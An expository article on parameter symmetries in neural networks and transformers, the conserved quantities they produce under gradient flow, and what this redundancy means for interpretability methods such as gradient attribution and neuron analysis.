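# Parameter symmetries and conserved quantities in neural network training, and what they mean for interpretability

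## What does it mean for different weights to compute the same function?

A parameter symmetry of a neural network is a transformation of its weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. Almost every architecture in use has such symmetries, so a trained network's weights are one of many settings, usually infinitely many, that compute the same function. This redundancy affects training, and it matters for interpretability because a network's internal values can change while its function stays the same.

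A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. An input passes through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, called an activation function. One widely used activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples.

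### The smallest network

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no activation function:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

The weight w₁ leads into the hidden neuron and w₂ leads out of it. With (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0.5), the hidden neuron's value is 2x and the output is x. With (1, 1), the hidden neuron's value is x and the output is also x. The two networks give the same output for every input, although the hidden value in the first is twice that in the second.

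The function depends only on the product of the weights. If we plot w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical, the pairs whose product is 1 form a hyperbola. One branch passes through (0.5, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), and its mirror image passes through (−1, −1). Every other nonzero product has its own hyperbola, and each hyperbola corresponds to a different function.

Suppose the network should output 1 when the input is 1, with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)². *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) uses this case to introduce the geometry of larger networks. The loss is constant along each hyperbola w₁w₂ = c and falls to zero where c = 1. The origin is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The best solutions therefore form the floor of a curved valley, and all of them have the same loss.

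Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill. With step size η the updates are

w₁ ← w₁ + η · w₂ · (1 − w₁w₂)
w₂ ← w₂ + η · w₁ · (1 − w₁w₂)

Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so two settings that compute the same function can train differently. For example, (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.25) both compute 0.5x. After one step with η = 0.1, they become (1.025, 0.55) and (2.0125, 0.35), whose products are about 0.56 and 0.70, so they no longer compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the general point that a symmetry preserves the loss but not its gradient.

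Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights, written together as θ, follow a smooth path whose velocity is the negative gradient of the loss, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists prefer it because some results that are exact for gradient flow are only approximate for finite steps. In the smallest network, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² at its starting value, which determines where on the valley floor the path ends. A path from (1, 0.5) ends near (1.20, 0.83) and one from (2, 0.25) ends near (2.04, 0.49), and the network computes f(x) = x at both endpoints.

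### Symmetries and orbits

A parameter symmetry is an invertible map T from weight settings to weight settings such that f(T(θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every input x. In the smallest network, each nonzero number c gives a symmetry that multiplies w₁ by c and divides w₂ by c. With c = 2, it takes (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). Applying two symmetries in turn gives another symmetry, and the inverse of a symmetry is also a symmetry, so together they form a mathematical group. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that symmetries can take it to, and two settings in the same orbit are equivalent weights.

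As c grows smoothly from 1 to 2, the weights slide along the hyperbola. A symmetry that comes in such a smooth family is continuous. Setting c = −1 flips the signs of both weights and moves them to the other branch. This symmetry is discrete, because c cannot change smoothly from 1 to −1 without passing through the forbidden value zero. The best-known discrete symmetry needs at least two hidden neurons. Swapping them, together with the weights into and out of each, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of ten interchangeable neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. As Zhao and colleagues describe in the survey, continuous symmetries turn a single solution into a connected set, while discrete ones create separate copies of it in weight space.

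In practice, researchers work with the orbits of the symmetries they know, which may not include every setting that computes a given function. In the smallest network, for example, the settings (0, 0) and (3, 0) both compute the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into the other. According to Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, it remains an open question for most architectures whether the known symmetries are complete.

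### Same function or same loss

Training reduces the loss on a particular dataset, usually an average over its examples, and a change of weights can leave that loss unchanged but change the function. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) therefore distinguishes functional symmetries from loss symmetries. Every functional symmetry is also a loss symmetry, but the converse is false. In the example above, the networks 0.5x and 1.5x both have loss 0.125, since one undershoots the target by as much as the other overshoots it. A map that exchanges them preserves the loss on this one-example dataset but changes the function.

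With some losses, changing the weights can change the network's outputs without changing the loss, whatever the dataset. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together preserves every inner product, so the loss stays the same.

The 2026 paper on discovering symmetries also formalises data-dependent symmetries, which need only preserve the network's outputs on a given batch of inputs. One construction works in a two-layer network with more hidden neurons than the batch has inputs. Given a batch of k inputs, it changes one hidden neuron arbitrarily and compensates by adjusting the outgoing weights of k others. The compensation can be exact whenever the activations of those k neurons on the k inputs form an invertible matrix. The old and new networks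 may still disagree on inputs outside the batch. Two networks that agree on all their training data can therefore compute different functions, and a difference found inside them may correspond to a real difference in behaviour on other inputs, which is impossible for equivalent weights. From here on, "symmetry" without qualification means a symmetry of the function.

### The parts of a transformer

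Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The token embedding is a table that assigns each token a vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and holds the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

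An attention head moves information between positions, using four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q is applied to the stream at the current position, and the key matrix W_K is applied to the stream at that position and every earlier one. The inner products of the query with the keys determine how much the head takes from each position. The value matrix W_V extracts what the head will move, and the output matrix W_O writes the weighted total back into the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward block) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies an activation function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale before each block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe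 two common versions, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries, and RMSNorm, which omits that step.

An attention head has no activation function between W_V and W_O, so its output depends on these matrices only through their product, just as f(x) in the smallest network depended only on w₂w₁. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues, who leave normalisation aside in their analysis, point out that rotating the residual stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

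### What interpretability researchers read

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Much depends on the first step, because the network's meaningful parts are not marked.

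The obvious parts are the individual weights and neurons. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means one entry of the MLP's hidden vector after the activation function. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the hidden vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix, so no axis would be special. Ferrando and colleagues explain that an activation function applied to each entry separately blocks general rotations, which makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful than entries elsewhere. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

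Researchers therefore also look at directions in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. The 2020 essay *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah and colleagues, defines a feature as such a direction, or linear combination of neurons, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists circuits that researchers have described in language models, including one for identifying the indirect object of a sentence and others built around induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that the token that followed it will come next.

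According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer may hold more features than it has neurons if each feature is active only rarely. Researchers usually look for these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then try to interpret each direction. Sharkey and colleagues object that the dictionary describes the activations that the network's mechanisms take in and put out, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights.

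### Facts about the function and facts about the network

Weights change along an orbit, and hidden activations often change with them. A measurement that gives different results for weights that compute the same function cannot be measuring a property of the function alone. Curvature is one such measurement. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) relates the sharpness of the valley in the two-weight network to the position along its floor. At a solution, the largest curvature of the loss is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at the equivalent weights (2, 0.5).

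Gradients can mislead more seriously, since researchers use them to decide which parts of a network matter. In the smallest network, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, so shrinking w₁ and enlarging w₂ to match makes w₁ look more important. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves a general version for components made of two multiplied factors. Under the theorem's conditions, rescaling the factors can put the components in any order by raw gradient score. Someone who keeps only the top-scoring components could therefore end up with any set of that size, depending on the scaling, even though rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions before the other components are removed.

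The statistician Cosma Shalizi applies the same reasoning to neurons in the online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023). Unit 37 of some network may respond to one particular grandmother's face. Shalizi argues that if the architecture allows hidden units to be mixed, as a linear network does, there are equivalent networks in which no single unit responds to that face, and it is only by luck in the starting weights that one does here. Activation functions rule out most such mixing, so the argument is stronger for the residual stream than for MLP neurons.

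Researchers disagree about how much should follow from a failure of this kind. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises and disputes the position of Barbiero and colleagues, who make invariance under symmetries part of the definition of interpretability. On their view, if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and give the same behaviour, any change in the explanation comes from the interpreter's choice of representation. The paper objects that this does not show how a violated symmetry makes an actual method fail, and that insisting on symmetries humans find natural could hide structure that affects behaviour. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) uses a more modest version as a test. It requires only that the same function receive the same measurement, which researchers can check without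 knowing the correct value.

The strict view fits claims about the function, but it is too strict for some other questions about a network. The random initialization and the training procedure, not the interpreter, usually determine the network's point on the orbit, and that point can affect how the network responds to training or intervention. The settings (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.25) compute the same function, but the size of w₁ helps predict how the next training step will change each one. Similarly, if unit 37 does carry the grandmother's face, switching it off will have a particular effect in this network, regardless of what switching off unit 37 does in equivalent networks.

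Even with the weights held fixed, a behaviour may also have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether interpretability's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation, and considers a pragmatic alternative in which an explanation need only support prediction or control. Symmetries raise a narrower question that mathematics can often settle, which is whether a given measurement would be the same at equivalent weights and, if not, what it can still establish about the network being studied.

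## Which changes to the weights leave the output unchanged?

In the smallest network, a factor c can move freely from one weight to the other because nothing stands between them. Most networks have an activation function in that place, and it determines which changes can pass through. Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ from an input x, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons, W₂ holds the weights out of them, b₁ and b₂ are trainable biases, and σ is the activation function. Suppose we replace W₁ and b₁ with GW₁ and Gb₁, where G is an invertible matrix. If some invertible matrix H satisfies σ(Gz) = Hσ(z) for every z, replacing W₂ with W₂H⁻¹ restores the original output. Zhao and colleagues derive several of the standard symmetries from this condition.

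### Networks with one hidden layer

An activation function that treats every neuron alike lets any permutation through. If the matrix P reorders the entries of a vector, then σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), because it makes no difference whether we reorder the values before or after applying the same function to each. The permutation symmetry is therefore

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹

Other symmetries depend on the activation function. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the output unchanged, since (−v)·tanh(−z) = v·tanh(z), where z is the neuron's input and v is an outgoing weight. A layer of ten tanh neurons has 1,024 such sign patterns, which combine with the possible orderings of the neurons to give about 3.7 billion equivalent settings.

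ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the output unchanged, as (v/c)·ReLU(cz) = v·ReLU(z) for each outgoing weight v. This doesn't work for negative c. For example, with c = −1 and z = 3, ReLU(−3) is 0 but −ReLU(3) is −3. Each neuron can be rescaled separately, so a layer of d ReLU neurons has d continuous degrees of freedom as well as d! orderings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses both rescaling and reordering to tighten estimates of how rich a set of functions such networks can represent.

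Many language models use smoother activation functions. GPT-2 uses GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, so we can reorder its MLP neurons without changing the output, but we can't rescale them. Llama models use SwiGLU, which computes two numbers for each hidden neuron and multiplies them. Only one of the two, the gate, passes through a nonlinear function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that we can therefore multiply the weights into the other number by c and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by c without changing the output.

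Without any activation function, every invertible matrix A gets through:

W₁ → AW₁, b₁ → Ab₁, W₂ → W₂A⁻¹

In a two-layer linear network, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged because W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = W₂W₁. With h hidden units, these symmetries have h² free parameters, compared with h in a ReLU network and none in a tanh network, whose symmetries are all discrete.

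Two further symmetries need no compensating change in a later layer. Batch normalisation subtracts from each neuron's value its mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by a positive c multiplies all three quantities by c, and the result stays the same:

(cz − c·mean) / (c·std) = (z − mean) / std

In practice the equality is very slightly inexact, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

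The softmax function turns a list of scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities, where item i has probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same number δ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(δ), which cancels. If the scores are Wx, adding the same vector g to every row of W changes every score by g·x, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, adding g to every token's row of a language model's unembedding matrix leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. The raw scores change, so this is a symmetry only if we take the probabilities to be the output.

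### Attention heads

An attention head contains two pairs of matrices with no activation function between them, so each pair has the freedom of a linear network. The score that position i gives to position j is the inner product of a query and a key:

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

Only the product W_QᵀW_K enters. For any invertible D × D matrix A, where D is the length of the query and key vectors, we can therefore make the change

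W_Q → AW_Q, W_K → (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K

Replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the attention scores unchanged because (AW_Q)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K. For example, we can double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key. Similarly, we can replace W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_OB⁻¹, for a separate invertible matrix B, because W_OB⁻¹BW_V = W_OW_V. We can also reorder the heads in a layer, since the layer adds up their results.

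Biases transform along with the weights, but key and value biases are also redundant. A key bias b adds the same amount, q·b, to every score for a query q, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The attention weights sum to 1, so a value bias passes through the head unchanged and only adds a constant vector that the layer's output bias could supply instead. Morrow (2026) proves both points in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. When Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare's text, the gradient for the key biases was numerically zero throughout training with every optimiser used.

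GPT-2 represents word order by adding a position vector to each token embedding, which leaves all these symmetries intact. Most newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns every pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ (W_K xⱼ)

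where the rotation Rⱼ₋ᵢ depends on the distance between the two positions. This matrix now stands between W_Q and W_K, so A and its inverse cancel for every distance only if A commutes with all the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. A matrix that mixes two pairs turning at different speeds does not commute with them. What remains is to turn and scale each pair separately, which takes two numbers per pair and D numbers per head. For a head with D = 64, the query–key freedom falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. RoPE also gives the key bias an effect, because its contribution to the score now varies with distance. The value–output freedom stays at D², since RoPE acts only on the scores.

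Grouped-query attention also reduces the freedom, because several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change to the shared key matrix must be undone in every query matrix of the group, so each group has one free matrix A instead of one per head. The same holds for B.

Morrow works out the query–key counts for each design. The table applies them to a layer with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 2 70B (64 query heads in 8 groups, D = 128) and adds the corresponding value–output counts.

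| Design | Query–key freedom | Value–output freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 | 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 |
| RoPE only | 64 × 128 = 8,192 | 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 |
| Grouped queries only | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 8 × 128² = 131,072 |
| Both, as in Llama 2 70B | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 8 × 128² = 131,072 |

With both features, more than 99% of the remaining freedom in the layer's attention is on the value–output side. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for equivalent weights that lose less accuracy when stored with few bits. It uses the value–output rotations but not the query–key ones, because RoPE allows too few of those to help.

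### The residual stream

We can rotate the residual stream without changing the output if we adjust every matrix connected to it to match, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. Let U be a rotation or reflection. We replace every embedding e with Ue, every matrix W that reads from the stream with WUᵀ, and every matrix W that writes to it with UW. A reading matrix then produces WUᵀUx = Wx, as before, and adding two rotated vectors gives their rotated sum, since Ux + Uy = U(x + y). All layers must use the same U because they all add to the same stream.

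Whether normalisation respects the rotation depends on its type. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. A rotation preserves length, so

RMSNorm(Ux) = U·RMSNorm(x)

A general invertible matrix would fail this check because it changes lengths by different amounts in different directions. RMSNorm layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, so their output depends on the choice of axes. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies these scales into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating a language model to make it easier to compress.

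LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes its input's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation can move useful information into that direction. In two dimensions, the vector (1, −1) has mean zero, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. A quarter turn takes it to (1, 1), which the subtraction reduces to (0, 0). LayerNorm therefore allows only rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed.

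*KroQuant* (2026) tested how rotation affects RMSNorm and LayerNorm by rotating 32 random vectors of length 64, normalising them and rotating them back. With RMSNorm, the result differed from ordinary normalisation by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error. With LayerNorm, the largest difference was 0.92.

The restriction can easily be removed by moving LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. This leaves the output unchanged because every block subtracts the mean from the stream before using it, so anything written along the all-ones direction has no effect. The normalisation that remains is RMSNorm, which allows any rotation of the stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula for this change.

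### How much redundancy does a real model have?

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads with D = 64, and it uses neither RoPE nor grouped queries. Every head has one free 64 × 64 matrix for its queries and keys and another for its values and outputs, so the number of independent directions in which the attention weights can move without changing the function is

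12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

Any invertible matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, combined with a stretch along perpendicular axes. The set of rotations of a 64-dimensional space has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 dimensions. Rotations therefore account for 288 × 2,016 = 580,608 of the redundant dimensions, and stretches account for the other 599,040. The distinction matters for the conserved quantities of gradient flow.

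The total is about 1% of the parameters in GPT-2 small. It agrees with the "over 1.1 million" that *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports for a transformer of similar size. Morrow shows that 1/(2H) of the attention weights in a standard layer with H heads are redundant, or 1/24 in GPT-2 small.

This freedom is spread over all the attention weights, even though it amounts to only about 1% of the parameter count. A suitable A can change almost any single entry of W_Q. Only combinations such as W_QᵀW_K are fixed.

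van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, adds the rotations of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has a stream of 768 dimensions and uses LayerNorm, so the allowed rotations contribute 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761 dimensions and bring the total to 1,473,409. This figure is slightly generous. GPT-2 uses a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding, so the learned scale of its last normalisation layer can move into the unembedding only if we give the two separate copies. On the other hand, the count leaves out the redundant key and value biases, which add 18,432 dimensions.

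For the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, van Nierop gives 201 million redundant dimensions. His formula assumes the full query–key freedom, but LLaMA uses RoPE, which reduces that freedom. Correcting for this lowers the count to about 118 million, or 0.2% of the parameters.

### Symmetries at particular weights or on particular data

The symmetries so far hold at every weight setting. Others hold only at certain settings. The simplest involves a dead neuron, a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is never positive. It always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any values.

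If a neuron's sum is always positive, ReLU passes it on unchanged, so the neuron is effectively linear. An invertible matrix can mix a group of such neurons, as in a linear network, provided that the new sums also stay positive.

Duplicated neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, so they have the same activation h. If their outgoing weights are v₁ and v₂, together they contribute (v₁ + v₂)h, so v₁ and v₂ can change without affecting the output as long as their sum stays the same. When v₁ = −v₂, the two contributions cancel, and the incoming weights can take any values, provided the two neurons still match.

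Larger groups can cancel even when no two of their members do. ReLU satisfies ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two neurons can together compute a linear function. Consider six neurons that respond to p, −p, q, −q, p + q and −(p + q), where p and q are weighted sums of the input. With outgoing weights 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, they contribute

p + q − (p + q) = 0

We can add any multiple of this pattern to the six outgoing weights without changing the function. The identity also holds for GELU, so GPT-2's MLP neurons could form such groups too. Duplicated and cancelling neurons change the geometry of a layer's activations, even though they don't change the output.

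Dead and always-active neurons are more common if we consider only a particular dataset. A neuron may output zero on every training example and still respond to some other input. If one pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the weights leading from it have no effect on the network's output on the training data, but they would affect its output on an image in which that pixel is bright. These symmetries are called data-dependent, and smaller datasets have more of them. For a single input, Zhao and colleagues give an explicit formula for changing W₂ to compensate for any invertible change to W₁, as long as the hidden activations are not all zero.

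### Is the list complete?

A list of symmetries is complete if the symmetries on it can turn any weight setting into any other that computes the same function. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that permutations and sign flips form a complete list for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, provided no neuron is unnecessary. A neuron is unnecessary if its outgoing weight is zero, its activation is constant, or it duplicates another neuron up to sign. Charles Fefferman later proved a similar theorem for tanh networks with many layers, under further conditions.

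In ReLU networks, permutations and rescalings do not always account for every change that leaves the output unchanged. For example, Zhao and colleagues note that no rescaling connects (a, b) = (0, 0) with (0, −1) for a single neuron ReLU(ax + b), although both settings output zero for every x. Researchers call such changes hidden symmetries. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce them. It also proves that if no layer is narrower than the input, there is a set of weight settings with positive volume that has no hidden symmetries. In its experiments, settings without hidden symmetries became more common as networks grew wider and less common as they grew deeper.

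*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) extends the existence result to networks whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. For some weight settings of such a network, the function it computes determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. The result does not guarantee that training will find one of these settings.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) explains that some hidden symmetries of ReLU networks involve at least three layers and cannot be built up from changes to one layer at a time, which never happens with tanh. The paper also gives a set of symmetries that connects any two ReLU networks computing the same function. A few months later, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) still described the general structure of equivalent settings as unknown beyond one hidden layer. The two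 papers seem to answer different questions, since a set of symmetries can connect all equivalent networks, perhaps by way of networks of other sizes, without describing the shape of the set of equivalent settings within one architecture. That shape can be irregular. According to Zhao and colleagues, the number of independent directions that change the function can vary even among settings that compute the same ReLU function.

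Wang and Wang prove that the only symmetries of standard attention are invertible changes to each head's query–key and value–output pairs, which are continuous, and reorderings of the heads. With RoPE, the query–key changes must also commute with its rotations. The theorem holds when the weight matrices have full rank, meaning that no dimension of the head is wasted, and the heads' attention patterns meet a further condition. In their tests on pretrained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the predicted symmetries preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other transformations produced large errors.

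Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove completeness for attention with RoPE by a different method. They also restate an earlier theorem for plain attention, which requires full rank and that no two heads have the same product of query and key weights. The second condition rules out an analogue of duplicated neurons: two heads with the same product attend to the same positions in the same proportions, so part of what one head writes could be moved to the other without changing the output. Both conditions hold for almost all weight settings, though training might bring a model close to an exception.

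These theorems cover a single attention layer, and a whole transformer has more symmetries. Wang and Wang describe the symmetries of a full model as a product of separate groups, one for each layer. That product leaves out rotations of the residual stream, which change the embeddings and every layer at once. Tran and colleagues know of no complete characterisation of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

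## What stays constant during training, and does every symmetry give such a constant?

A continuous symmetry changes the weights without changing the loss, so the loss is flat in that direction. Gradient flow moves the weights in the direction of steepest descent, which is perpendicular to every flat direction. For many symmetries, this keeps some function of the weights at its starting value throughout training. Such a function is called a conserved quantity, and the statement that it stays constant is a conservation law, or "law" for short. Rotations restrict the motion in the same way but give no conserved quantity. They make up about half of the redundancy in GPT-2 small's attention weights.

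### From a flat direction to a constant

In the smallest network, f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x, the rescaling symmetry takes (w₁, w₂) to (cw₁, w₂/c). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives the direction in which the weights begin to move:

(w₁, −w₂)

At (2, 1), for example, the direction is (2, −1), so w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂ shrinks. The loss has no slope in this direction. Since the slope in any direction is the inner product of that direction with the gradient, we have

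w₁ · ∂L/∂w₁ − w₂ · ∂L/∂w₂ = 0

Gradient flow sets dw₁/dt = −∂L/∂w₁ and dw₂/dt = −∂L/∂w₂. Substituting these gives

w₁ · dw₁/dt − w₂ · dw₂/dt = 0

By the chain rule, the left side is half the rate of change of w₁² − w₂², so w₁² − w₂² never changes.

The derivation up to the last equation works for any continuous symmetry. The final step works only if the left side is the rate of change of some function of the weights. That function was easy to identify here, but for some symmetries none exists.

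The argument does not depend on the training data. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) defines a conserved quantity as one that keeps its value during training for every dataset and every starting point. The paper shows that a smooth function is conserved exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to the loss gradient for every possible training example. In the smallest network, the loss gradient is always a multiple of (w₂, w₁). The quantity w₁² − w₂² is conserved because its gradient, (2w₁, −2w₂), is perpendicular to that vector.

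These laws are exact only for gradient flow, since finite steps, noise and weight decay all disturb them.

### One function, two endpoints

Suppose that the target slope is 1, so the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)², and that training starts at (2, 1). The network computes 2x, which is too steep, so both weights shrink. As they do, w₁² − w₂² stays at 3. The path therefore follows the hyperbola w₁² − w₂² = 3 until it reaches the valley floor, where w₁w₂ = 1. Solving the two equations together gives

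w₁² = (3 + √(3² + 4)) / 2 ≈ 3.303

so training ends near (1.817, 0.550).

If training starts at (1.5, 1.5) instead, the conserved quantity is zero, so the weights stay equal and end at (1, 1). Both trained networks compute f(x) = x, but with different weights.

These two runs start with slightly different functions, 2x and 2.25x, but that difference doesn't explain why they end in different places. A run from (√2, √2) starts with the same function as the run from (2, 1), 2x, but it ends at (1, 1), as the 2.25x run does.

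| Start | Function at the start | w₁² − w₂² | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2x | 3 | (1.817, 0.550) |
| (√2, √2) | 2x | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25x | 0 | (1, 1) |

The starting weights determine which hyperbola training follows, and the data determine where on it training ends. With a target slope of 3, training from (2, 1) moves along the same hyperbola in the opposite direction and ends near (2.203, 1.362).

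The conserved quantity also affects how fast the network learns. Let p = w₁w₂ be the slope of the function and let C be the value of w₁² − w₂². For a target slope of 1, the two weight equations combine into

dp/dt = √(C² + 4p²) · (1 − p)

At p = 2, the slope falls at a rate of 5 if training started at (2, 1) and at a rate of 4 if it started at (√2, √2). The individual weights no longer appear in the equation, so p and C are enough to predict the function at every later time. Marcotte and colleagues describe a class of models in which the same reduction is possible, so the starting weights affect how the function changes during training only through such constants.

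A conserved quantity can prevent a network from reaching a solution. If training starts at (w₁, w₂) = (1, −1), w₁² − w₂² stays at zero, so the path cannot leave the line w₂ = −w₁. It approaches the saddle point at the origin and never reaches w₁w₂ = 1.

### A sum, a norm and a difference

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive laws for three kinds of symmetry that are common in practical networks.

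The first is the softmax shift, which adds the same number to every weight in one column of the matrix that produces the scores. This moves the column in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to that direction, so the derivatives for the column add up to zero and the sum of its weights stays constant. The column's weights therefore stay on a hyperplane.

We can check this for the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification and next-token prediction. Its derivative with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the derivatives sum to zero. In a language model whose unembedding matrix is separate from its embedding, this gives one conserved sum for each coordinate of the residual stream. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that a softmax layer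 on its own has no other conserved quantities.

Batch normalisation gives the weights into a neuron a scale symmetry, meaning that rescaling them does not change the loss. Rescaling moves the weights along the weight vector itself, so the gradient is perpendicular to that vector. Gradient flow can therefore turn the vector but cannot change its length, which keeps the weights on a sphere.

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU gives a conserved difference. Let a neuron have incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. Rescaling moves them in the direction (w, b, −v), so gradient flow keeps

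|w|² + b² − |v|²

constant. For example, if a neuron without a bias has incoming weights (3, 4) and a single outgoing weight of 1, its conserved quantity is 25 − 1 = 24. If training raises the outgoing weight to 5, the squared length of the incoming weights must rise to 49, and their length from 5 to 7. The data may turn the incoming vector in any direction, but they cannot change one length without the other.

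Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, had already proved this law for every hidden neuron in networks of any depth with ReLU or linear activations. Summing over the neurons in a layer shows that the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring weight matrices is also constant in a network without biases. The layer version extends to convolutional networks, which use the same weights at many positions in an image. If the weights start small, the conserved differences are small and stay small, even if the weights grow large. The weights are called balanced when the difference is exactly zero.

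Other activation functions change the formula. Nguyen and Montúfar consider networks that raise each neuron's input to a fixed power r. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by c multiplies the activation by cʳ, so the outgoing weights must be divided by cʳ to keep the output the same. The conserved quantity becomes |w|² + b² − r|v|². In SwiGLU, the law applies to the weights into the ungated number and the weights out of the neuron, since only these can be multiplied and divided by the same factor without changing the output. GELU allows no such rescaling, so GPT-2's MLP neurons, which use GELU, have no such law. Permutations and sign flips give no law either, because they are discrete and so have no direction along which to differentiate.

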